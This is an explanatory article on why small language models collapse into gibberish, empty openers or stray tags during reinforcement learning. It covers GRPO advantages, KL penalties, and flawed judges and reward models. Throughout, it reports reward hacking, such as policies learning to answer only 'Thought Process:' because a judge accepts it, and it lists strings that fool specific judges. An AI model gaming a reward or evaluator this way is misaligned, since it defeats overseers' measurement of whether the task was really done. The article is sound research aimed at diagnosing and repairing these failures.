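# Nonsensical output in reinforcement learning of small language models: weak model, flawed reward or training fault?

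## What is degenerate output, and how does reinforcement learning act on a language model?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this training method to make models better at mathematics, operating software tools and giving answers people prefer. Small models, roughly those with 0.1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), sometimes end up writing nonsense as a result.

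Nonsensical output takes several forms. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that language models used for scoring can accept a lone colon as a correct answer. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, saw a 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies shrink to a tag that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the tag that ends the message. An undated blog post, *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, shows a model of the same size writing random digits until it reaches its length limit.

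Each of these outputs could have any of three causes: the model may have been too weak for the task, the reward may have favoured the nonsense, or the training procedure may have damaged a capable model under a sound reward. It is rarely possible to tell which from the text alone, since a string of digits looks the same in each case. Telling them apart usually requires examining the model, the reward and the training procedure.

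### Tokens and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the policy again on the longer text. The program stops when it draws an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

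The vocabulary also contains control tokens, which mark where a message ends or where a call to an outside tool begins. The software around the model acts on these tokens, so one misplaced control token can ruin an answer even if all its words are fine.

Small changes in token probabilities can have large effects on whole answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the policy has a 1 percent chance of emitting a stray symbol at each position, a 200-token answer contains no stray symbols with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 percent, so about 87 percent of such answers contain at least one.

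### The training loop

A training step starts with a prompt, such as an arithmetic problem. The trainer samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, from the current policy. The run that ended in digits used eight rollouts per prompt. A scorer gives each rollout a number, the reward. The trainer converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the rest of its group. The optimizer then updates the model's parameters so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. The next step begins with the updated policy.

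This loop directly adjusts the probability only of text the model has already sampled. It doesn't show the model correct answers, and only the reward distinguishes good samples from bad ones.

That reward can come from three kinds of scorer. A learned reward model is a neural network that developers train on human comparisons between answers, and it outputs one number for a whole response. A language-model judge is a general language model instructed to grade responses. In the setting Zhao and colleagues studied, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and its yes or no becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A rule-based checker is an ordinary program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, lists unit tests, exact-match checks and F1 scores (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) as examples. Hao and colleagues used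 a checker that returns 1 if the model's tool calls both leave a simulated system in the right final state and match a reference path, and 0 otherwise.

The scorers have different weak points. A learned reward model gives unpredictable scores to text unlike its training data, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a length cap that regularly cuts answers off as one common cause of such text. A judge may accept something that merely looks like the start of an answer. A checker computes exactly what its programmer wrote, so flattery and politeness don't raise the score, but the rule itself may be badly chosen. A strict checker also gives a near miss the same 0 as gibberish, which matters a good deal when the model is weak.

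### From reward to advantage

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind both the broken tags and the digits, computes the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of that rollout and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive value means a score above the group's mean, a negative value a score below it.

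If one of eight rollouts earns 1 and the other seven earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125. The squared deviations add up to 0.875. Dividing by seven, for the sample standard deviation, gives 0.125, and the square root is about 0.354. The rollout that earned 1 has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about +2.47, and each of the others has −0.125 / 0.354, or about −0.35. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a rival update rule, points out that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, divide by eight instead of seven, which would give +2.65 and −0.38.

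With the sample standard deviation, other groups of eight come out like this:

| Rollouts with reward 1 | Advantage of each rewarded rollout | Advantage of each unrewarded rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none present | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none present |

A rare success is reinforced most strongly, which is desirable when it is a correct solution to a hard problem. But the formula contains only rewards, so if a judge wrongly rewards a rollout that is just a colon while seven genuine attempts fail, the colon gets the +2.47.

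Dividing by the group's own spread also removes the absolute size of the differences between scores. Eight useless answers, seven scoring 0 and one scoring 0.01, produce almost the same advantages as the group in the worked example. (The match is not exact because implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) GRPO compares answers only with others in the group, so it can reinforce the best of eight useless answers about as strongly as if it were good.

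When all eight rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. This happens whether the eight answers are all correct, all wrong or all the same punctuation mark. He and colleagues call this advantage collapse, and found it in 28 to 45 percent of training batches when they trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. If a policy already writes nonsense and every rollout in the group is equally bad, the reward cannot move the policy back towards sensible output.

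The model can still change when the advantage is zero, because many training objectives contain extra terms that do not depend on the reward, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model or a bonus for variety. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six buckets by how much the rewards varied within each prompt's rollouts. As the variation shrank, the part of the update that came from the task also shrank, but the part that came from the extra terms stayed about the same size. The extra terms therefore dominated the update on prompts with nearly equal rewards.

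### From advantage to update

The core of the update is a product of two things. One is the direction in parameter space that makes a token more likely, and the other is the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy. GRPO with a single score per answer gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether or not that token contributed to the reward. If a correct solution contains a stray tag, the tag gets the same advantage as the rest of the solution.

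The length of an answer also affects how much each of its tokens counts in training. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group, so a four-token answer and a 200-token answer carry equal total weight, and each token of the short one counts fifty times as much. When a very short answer earns a reward, the update is therefore concentrated on a few tokens. Later variants change this weighting. For example, the current version of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, averages over all tokens in the group together.

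Most versions also limit how far one batch of rollouts can change the policy. When the trainer takes several optimization steps on the same batch, a clipping rule removes a token's contribution to the update once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction from its value at sampling time, often by about 20 percent. The rule doesn't limit the total change over many batches. Hugging Face's trainer takes only one optimization step per batch by default, so the rule has no effect under that setting.

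### Measures of drift and spread, and training by imitation

The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The trainer estimates this divergence by sampling text from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to text that the reference model would rarely produce.

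A trainer can subtract a multiple of this divergence from the objective to keep the policy close to its starting point. Hugging Face sets the multiple to zero by default, in line with recent practice, and logs the divergence only when the multiple is nonzero, so a run on default settings leaves no direct record of how far the policy drifted. Even when logged, the divergence measures only distance, which also increases when a model learns something new.

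Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 (in natural-logarithm units) when two tokens share it equally. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a large fall in entropy during training that leaves most of the probability on a limited set of tokens.

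Output can be nonsensical when entropy is very low or very high. A policy that always answers with the same colon has an entropy near zero, while one that draws each digit with equal probability has an entropy of about 2.3 nats. Wang and colleagues note that falling entropy can also be harmless, because a model often becomes more certain as it gets better at a task.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each token in them. Developers often run it before reinforcement learning so that the model starts with the right format and some ability at the task. SFT requires example answers, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's output.

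### What goes wrong on the page

Degenerate output is text that no reader could use as an answer. The plainest kind is gibberish, which consists of tokens that form no meaningful sequence, such as random digits. A practitioner's log, *Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), separates gibberish from another failure in the same project, in which the model's predictions grew until they hit a cap of 1,024 tokens. This distinction is sensible because an answer cut off by the cap may have been leading to a usable one.

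Fragments and stray tokens are pieces of valid structure in the wrong place. Hao and colleagues sorted the outputs of their tool-using models into four states that show how this damage progresses. A healthy tool call has matching opening and closing tags around a valid command. A healthy response is coherent prose with no tool tags and a proper end marker. Polluted text mixes the two, for instance when a sentence breaks off into an empty tool call. Collapsed output has only the markers, with no content between them. In their run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, polluted text became common before collapse took over, so it may serve as a warning.

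Repetition is a kind of degenerate output in which the words make sense once but then recur again and again. It can set in very fast. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a run in which the first odd readings appeared at step 361 and training had collapsed by step 365, with one parameter update per step. The researchers counted a response as highly repetitive when its repetition score exceeded 0.2, but the model also came to repeat itself in ways that their detection function missed.

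Near-empty answers end before giving any content. In the failed run of Zhao and colleagues, response length fell below 30 tokens and the policy settled on openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". These openers are correct English, but they count as degenerate because nothing follows them. Shortness alone is weak evidence of degenerate output, since "42" may be a complete answer to an arithmetic problem.

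Some outputs fit more than one of the four kinds. For example, a tool tag followed by an end marker is both a fragment and nearly empty. The kinds do not necessarily have separate causes.

Wang and colleagues describe a different failure, which they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning reads well and varies from sample to sample but hardly depends on the question. To detect it, they took a batch of prompts and checked which prompt made each piece of reasoning most probable. If the reasoning has lost its connection to the input, this method identifies the correct prompt no more often than chance, which is 1.56 percent with 64 prompts. Entropy does not reveal the problem because it measures variety among answers to one prompt, and templated answers keep that variety. Across their experiments, a measure of dependence on the input correlated with final performance at +0.39, whereas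 the entropy measures correlated at −0.11 to −0.14. Templated text falls outside degenerate output because a reader can follow it and may even find a correct answer in it, but it shows that a run can go wrong long before the output looks broken.

Wrong answers also don't count as degenerate output. Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model of Hao and colleagues averaged 3.5 percent on a benchmark of multi-step tool use, yet early in training it still produced legible, mostly well-formed calls and sentences. After reinforcement learning alone, its score fell only slightly, to zero.

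### Three candidate causes

A capability problem exists when the starting model almost never produces an output that deserves reward, or is incoherent before training begins. The fault lies in the rollouts, and the scorer may be flawless.

In a reward problem, the reward scores some degenerate output as high as, or higher than, good answers. An optimizer that works correctly then trains the model to produce nonsense. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. A model can also hack a reward with fluent, well-formed text.

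A training fault makes outputs degenerate even though the reward and the starting model are adequate. The fault can lie in the update procedure, its settings, such as the size of each update, or its numerics. Numerical problems can arise because many trainers, for speed, sample rollouts with one piece of software and compute updates with another. *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a page of documentation for a training library, explains that the two can assign different probabilities to the same text even with identical parameters, because they implement the same operations differently. The update is then based on samples from a slightly different policy than the one it changes.

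Under these definitions, a single run can have more than one cause of nonsensical output. Diagnosis matters because each cause calls for work on a different part of the training loop. Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by training it on empty openers labeled "no". That repair does not help a model that cannot solve the problems. More example answers may help such a model without making the judge any harder to fool.

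Some repairs hide the cause of degenerate output without removing it. A strong KL penalty, for example, keeps the policy close to its starting point, so a policy that began by writing sentences will probably go on writing them. But if the judge still accepts a colon as an answer, the reward is still flawed, and the output may degenerate when someone lowers the penalty or trains for longer.

The same repair can also work for one model and fail for a related one. When Hao and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on the tool-use benchmark rose from 3.5 to 17.25 percent, but Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 12.5 percent to zero. They attribute the drop mainly to a mismatch in prompt format between the two stages of training, which more example answers in the old format would presumably not have fixed.

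## When does the reward itself pay for nonsense?

A worthless string can receive a high reward without the policy learning to produce it. When the reference model almost never generates the string, a KL penalty can outweigh the reward. With a smaller penalty, the same string can have the highest reward of any output after the penalty is subtracted.

### What the objective prefers

Without a KL penalty, the objective is just the average reward of the policy's answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring string. The objective has no term for fluency or sense, so this can be an odd string that scores only slightly higher than the best proper answer. If several strings share the top score, any division of the probability among them is equally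 good. Such ties are common with a judge that outputs only 0 or 1. If it accepts both a full solution and a lone colon, both earn the same reward, and which one the policy ends up writing depends on the course of training.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this collapse onto one string from the problem of a flawed reward. Even if the reward ranked every answer perfectly, the best policy would always give the same good answer. The output becomes nonsense only if the highest-scoring string is nonsense.

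A KL penalty with weight $b$ changes the objective to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward of string $x$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. This objective has an exact best policy:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}$$

The formula multiplies each string's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the string's reward, and the constant $Z$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that view, a developer can fail by defining a bad target distribution, which is a reward problem, or by defining a good one and not reaching it, which is a training fault.

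To see when the target is bad, take two classes of output, nonsense and good answers, and suppose that all strings within a class earn the same reward. Under the best policy, the odds of nonsense against good answers are

$$\frac{P^*(\text{nonsense})}{P^*(\text{good})} = \frac{p_N}{p_G}\,e^{(r_N-r_G)/b}$$

where $p_N$ and $p_G$ are the probabilities of the two classes under the reference model and $r_N$ and $r_G$ are their rewards.

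Suppose the reference model produces nonsense with probability 0.000001 and good answers with probability 0.2, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Good answers are then 200,000 times as likely as nonsense at the start. At $b = 0.1$, the worst possible reward, which gives nonsense 1 and good answers 0, multiplies the odds of nonsense by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so nonsense is still only about 0.11 times as likely as good answers. At $b = 0.01$, a reward gap of about 0.12 makes the two equally likely, and any larger gap makes nonsense more likely.

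In general, the objective favours nonsense when

$$r_N - r_G > b\,\ln\frac{p_G}{p_N}$$

The table gives the reward gap needed for several penalty weights and starting probabilities of nonsense, with the starting probability of good answers fixed at 0.2. A gap above 1 is impossible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Penalty weight $b$ | Nonsense 1 in 1,000 | Nonsense 1 in a million | Nonsense 1 in a trillion |
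|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.22 | 2.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.026 |

The required gap depends far more on the penalty weight than on how rare the nonsense is, because rarity enters only through its logarithm. At $b = 0.01$, making the nonsense a million times rarer roughly doubles the required gap, from 0.12 to 0.26. Making the penalty ten times weaker cuts the gap to a tenth.

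If nonsense and good answers both earn 1, the odds stay at 1 to 200,000 for any positive $b$, so a tie is harmless as long as there is some penalty. But a judge that accepts colons can still be unsafe when it also accepts correct solutions, because the exact solution assumes that the policy can raise the probability of exactly the strings that earn the reward. A real model often can't separate its right attempts from its wrong ones, and shifts much more easily between attempting the problem and not attempting it. It is therefore fairer to compare the average reward of an honest attempt with that of an empty answer. If honest attempts earn 0.6 on average and a judge accepts some empty phrase on 90 percent of problems, the empty phrase earns 0.3 more on average, well over the threshold at $b = 0.01$.

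The published penalty weight can also overstate the protection. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation stretches the reward gap. In a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, the sample standard deviation is never above about 0.53, so a full reward gap turns into an advantage gap of at least 1.87. A nominal weight of 0.1 then acts roughly like 0.053 or less on the original scale. For nonsense at one in a million, a full reward gap wins as soon as the weight is below about 0.082. So the $b = 0.1$ case, which looked safe, is probably not safe under GRPO. (This is only a rough conversion, since the standard deviation differs from group to group and changes as the policy changes.)

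Whether a policy learns to produce a nonsensical string that the reward favors also depends on whether it ever samples that string. A string that appears once in a million rollouts may never appear in a short run.

### Scores without a ceiling

A KL penalty can fail in another way when the reward is a learned model's score, which has no fixed upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat this score as the true quality of an answer plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, which makes extreme values more common than under a bell curve. They prove that if errors make the scores heavy-tailed while true quality is light-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with quality no better than the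 reference model's.

Suppose a policy raises the total probability of all outputs scoring above some high value $t$ to $c/t$. Those outputs then add at least about $c$ to the average score. For example, let $c$ be 10 and the original chance of a score above $t$ be $t^{-3}$. With $t$ at 10,000, the policy raises a one-in-a-trillion event to one in a thousand, which adds about 10 points and about 0.02 nats of divergence. With $t$ at a million, the same gain adds only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a high score fell exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the divergence would stay near 10 nats however large $t$ was.

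This theorem is a poor description of a model that writes nonsense on every prompt. The policy in the example writes strange, high-scoring text once in a thousand answers and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The average reward would rise sharply while nearly every sample still looked normal.

It is also unclear whether real reward models have such tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on random tokens and on ordinary model-written text mostly followed a bell curve, with one ambiguous case. Using the best string they found for the larger model in 1 percent of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Because the string is so improbable under the reference model, this would also increase the KL divergence from that model by about 13 nats. They could not search all strings, so worse ones may exist.

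This failure cannot occur with a bounded reward, such as a 0 or 1 from a judge or rule-based checker. A bounded reward can still favour nonsense, however, as the odds above show.

Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee good outcomes either. Kwa and colleagues show that quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption. If a scorer is exact about very good and very bad answers but noisy about middling ones, the top scores go to middling answers that it happens to overrate. Selecting harder for high scores then only brings the average quality back to middling.

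### Judges that accept empty answers

In the collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues, the reward strongly favoured nonsense. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 questions with a starting KL weight of 0.01, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its answers. As the answers shrank to a few words, the KL divergence surged, unlike in a healthy run. The researchers then gave the policy 5,000 other questions. It answered only "Thought Process:" to 94 percent of them, and most of the remaining answers were similar openers. The judge marked about 90 percent of these answers as correct.

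This output scored higher under the training objective than honest attempts did. If the starting model writes the nonsense once in a million answers, as assumed earlier, then at a penalty weight of 0.01 honest attempts would have had to earn more than about 0.78 on average to score higher. A pretrained model presumably writes a bare opener much more often than that, which raises that threshold. The trainer also normalized the rewards, which tends to weaken the penalty. The optimizer need not have malfunctioned to find an answer that earned about 0.9 without any mathematics.

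Zhao and colleagues then tested how common this weakness is among judges. The judges date from 2024 and 2025. They submitted each of ten worthless answers, including a blank space, a full stop, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:", as the response to every problem in five benchmarks. The false-positive rate is the share of problems on which a judge accepts such an answer as correct.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Worst string and benchmark (%) |
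|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 |

The right-hand column matters more for training, since a policy needs only one string that works. General-Verifier, a model its developers tuned specifically for checking answers, looks fairly safe on average. But on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it accepted "Thought process:" 87 percent of the time, while it almost never accepted a full stop or a comma. An evaluation that tried only punctuation would have missed this.

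Larger judges were often easier to fool. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter judge had the lowest false-positive rate, but it was useless because its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's beyond chance. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, where agreement was also high, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response they are supposed to grade. They have some evidence for this. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 87.6 percent to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1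 percent, so their explanation can't account for all the false positives.

Asking a judge to reason before it decides helped in some cases and made the problem worse in others. When Zhao and colleagues combined written reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts, the 72-billion-parameter judge's rate on a multi-subject benchmark fell from 51.4 to 5.3 percent, but the 7-billion-parameter judge's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent.

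### A verifier that got better on paper and worse in training

In mathematics, developers can avoid judges by using rules that compare the final answer with the reference. Such rules rarely reward nonsense. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that when three common rule-based checkers accept an answer, it is correct more than 99 percent of the time. However, the checkers rejected on average about 14 percent of correct answers, mostly because the answers used a different format.

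To recover those lost answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which rules check each answer first and a language model rechecks whatever they reject. The rules reject nearly all nonsense and so pass it on to the language model, which makes the hybrid about as easy to fool with a stray symbol as the language model alone.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against two versions of the hybrid. One used an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the other used the same model after extra training as a verifier. On a fixed set of examples, the trained verifier recognized 62 percent of the correct answers that the rules had missed, compared with 49 percent for the off-the-shelf model. A larger share of the answers it accepted were also right.

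In reinforcement learning, the trained verifier did worse than the off-the-shelf model. After about 450 iterations with the trained verifier, the training reward jumped. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and its grades did not rise with the reward. Towards the end of the run, those grades fell steeply and the policy's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks collapsed. The policy had begun writing either a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. With the off-the-shelf model in the hybrid, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout, and the best checkpoint averaged 57.3 percent on the benchmarks, compared with 55.6 percent with the trained verifier and 55.0 percent with rules alone.

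Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the judge in this experiment, also accepts some empty answers. If it did so here, the true damage was larger than the measured gap between the two rewards.

More surprisingly, the off-the-shelf model also accepted a lot of nonsense. In a separate test with 471 problems, it accepted empty symbols 23.6 percent of the time and gibberish 20.8 percent of the time. The trained verifier's rates were 29.5 and 10.6 percent. It was better at rejecting gibberish in this test, yet gibberish was one of the two things the policy learned to write. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the off-the-shelf model. False-positive rates on a fixed list of strings can show that a reward problem exists, but they are a poor guide to which verifier will fail first.

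The two groups disagree about whether larger judges are harder to fool. Among the general-purpose judges Huang and colleagues tested, larger ones mostly were. Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols only 0.4 percent of the time, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the same model accepted a colon on 86.6 percent of problems from a mathematics benchmark. The problems and exact strings seem to differ too little to explain that gap, so the prompt is a likelier reason. Zhao and colleagues normally showed the judge the question, and removing it eliminated most of the errors in mathematics. Huang and colleagues describe adding the question as a change for their trained verifiers, which suggests that their general-purpose judges did not see it. Those judges also wrote out reasoning before the verdict. If this is right, a false-positive rate depends on both the judge and its prompt, and neither "use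 a bigger judge" nor "use a mid-sized judge" is reliable advice.

### Learned reward models, from declining quality to gibberish

For learned reward models, the classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against those, and watched what the large model thought of the results. Its score, which they call the gold reward, first rose and then fell, while the score from the small model kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward in reinforcement learning followed

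$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The gold reward returns to its starting value at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is $e$ times as large. So if the curve holds that far out, all the gains are gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

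The gold reward at a given divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their settings. The gold reward also peaked at almost the same divergence for their 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the same curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The curve fits well there too, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem. In the same experiments, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

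The other direction concerns data, a dependence that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive and test a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of human-style comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the data, further drift brings no further gain and risks a decline. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of drift. The law fitted well for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. For a developer with a small reward model this is sobering, because collecting more preferences is a slow way to buy room for optimization.

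None of these curves measures nonsense directly, since the gold reward can also fall when answers are legible but padded, flattering or wrong. One of the optimization methods Aouad and colleagues used only picks the best of several answers written by the reference model, which would seldom include gibberish. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) state in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that reward hacking in such models rarely looks like total collapse of the task and usually produces an answer that looks good to the evaluator. A reward model can cause degenerate output only if it rates gibberish above sensible text.

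Reward models can rate gibberish above real answers. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, compared meaningless strings with reference answers written by GPT-5. One of their targets was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave the GPT-5 answers an average of 17.5 points. Two sets of gibberish, made up of repeated fragments of code and scraps of several languages, averaged 33.6 and 43.8. In the second set, all 800 strings outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. A related reward model built on Qwen3-8B scored more than 90 percent of the gibberish above the reference answers.

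Ordinary random text does not have this effect. Uniformly random tokens averaged −3.4 points on the first reward model, and none of them beat a reference answer. Reward models therefore give high scores to particular patterns rather than to gibberish in general, and even those patterns can lose most of their score when shortened. Cutting one set of strings from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered the average from above 30 points to about 7.

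The KL penalty gives an ordinary training run some protection against ending up with long gibberish, because every improbable token increases the penalty. The best string that Kwa and colleagues found, which had at most 133 tokens, had a log-probability of about −1,340 under their reference model, or around 10 nats per token. At that rate, moving to one specific string of 2,048 tokens would add over 20,000 nats of KL divergence. The 26-point advantage of the best gibberish over the GPT-5 answers would outweigh the resulting penalty only if the penalty weight were below about 0.0013. Moving to a family of similar strings would add somewhat less divergence. An opener such as "Thought process:" adds a few nats at most, not counting the divergence added by stopping right after it.

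A modest penalty is thus much better at keeping a policy away from unusual gibberish than from short, familiar phrases. Without a penalty, which is now a common default, only the difficulty of finding the gibberish keeps the policy from learning it.

### Repairing the reward

To retrain their judge on empty openers, Zhao and colleagues sampled 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, typically one such as "To solve the problem, we need to find…". They labelled all these sentences as wrong, mixed them with 160,000 existing graded answers, and trained two new judges, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. None of the ten test strings appeared in the added data.

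The average false-positive rate fell to 0.1 percent for the smaller judge and 0.8 percent for the larger one, with worst single cases of 2.9 and 5.4 percent respectively. The judges didn't achieve this by rejecting everything. The 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, and its accuracy on a public test of judges was 94.5 percent.

Most of the average improvement seems to come from ordinary training as a judge rather than from the 20,000 truncated answers. Multi-sub RM, which its developers trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples alone, had an average rate of 1.1 percent, against 12.6 percent for the untrained model under a general-purpose prompt. The truncated answers mainly removed the remaining bad cases, such as the 11.5 percent rate for a blank space on general reasoning questions. Those cases matter most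 because a policy can exploit a single string that works.

A near-zero rate on ten strings measures only how the judge handles those ten. Zhao and colleagues showed that new strings that fool a judge are easy to find. One of them, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half the GSM8K problems. The trained verifier of Huang and colleagues shows that a judge can improve on a fixed test and then fail when a policy trains against it.

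Huang and colleagues did run that harder test on another type of verifier. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. A discriminative verifier gives the verdict directly. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify, a discriminative verifier, accepted empty symbols in 0.2 percent of cases and gibberish in none. When it supplied the reward for a full training run, its verdicts stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on average, and the policy did not collapse. This was one run with one policy, but it is better evidence than a static test, and it suggests that a small verifier can be hard to fool.

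Learned reward models need examples of bad text for the same reason. As a precaution, Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, added a few hundred examples of random tokens and truncated responses, each scored −5.0, to the training data of their reward models. The truncated responses cover simple failures that a policy is likely to produce. The random tokens may help less, because the reward models that Zhang and colleagues fooled already gave random tokens low scores. Training on the specific gibberish that a reward model wrongly scores highly would be a more direct remedy, which Zhang and colleagues propose but leave to future work to test.

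## When does a weak starting model lead to nonsense?

A starting model can be weak in two ways. It may already write incoherent text before reinforcement learning begins, which a few dozen samples will usually reveal. Or it may write sensible text that almost never earns a reward, in which case it is much less obvious how the lack of reward could lead to nonsense during training.

### Incoherent before training begins

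In a Stanford course project, *Leveraging RL to Improve LLM Response Generation*, Hellman found that Qwen2.5-0.5B frequently wrote long, degenerate answers after SFT alone. Anyone who looked only at the end of a later reinforcement learning run could easily have blamed the reward.

How incoherent a model is also depends on the task. In *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, Tattersall (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply whole numbers and to put its working and its answer between tags. Before any training, the model got the format wrong on 1 percent of two-digit problems and 34 percent of five-digit problems. When the prompt contained no worked example, the model often left the space for its working empty.

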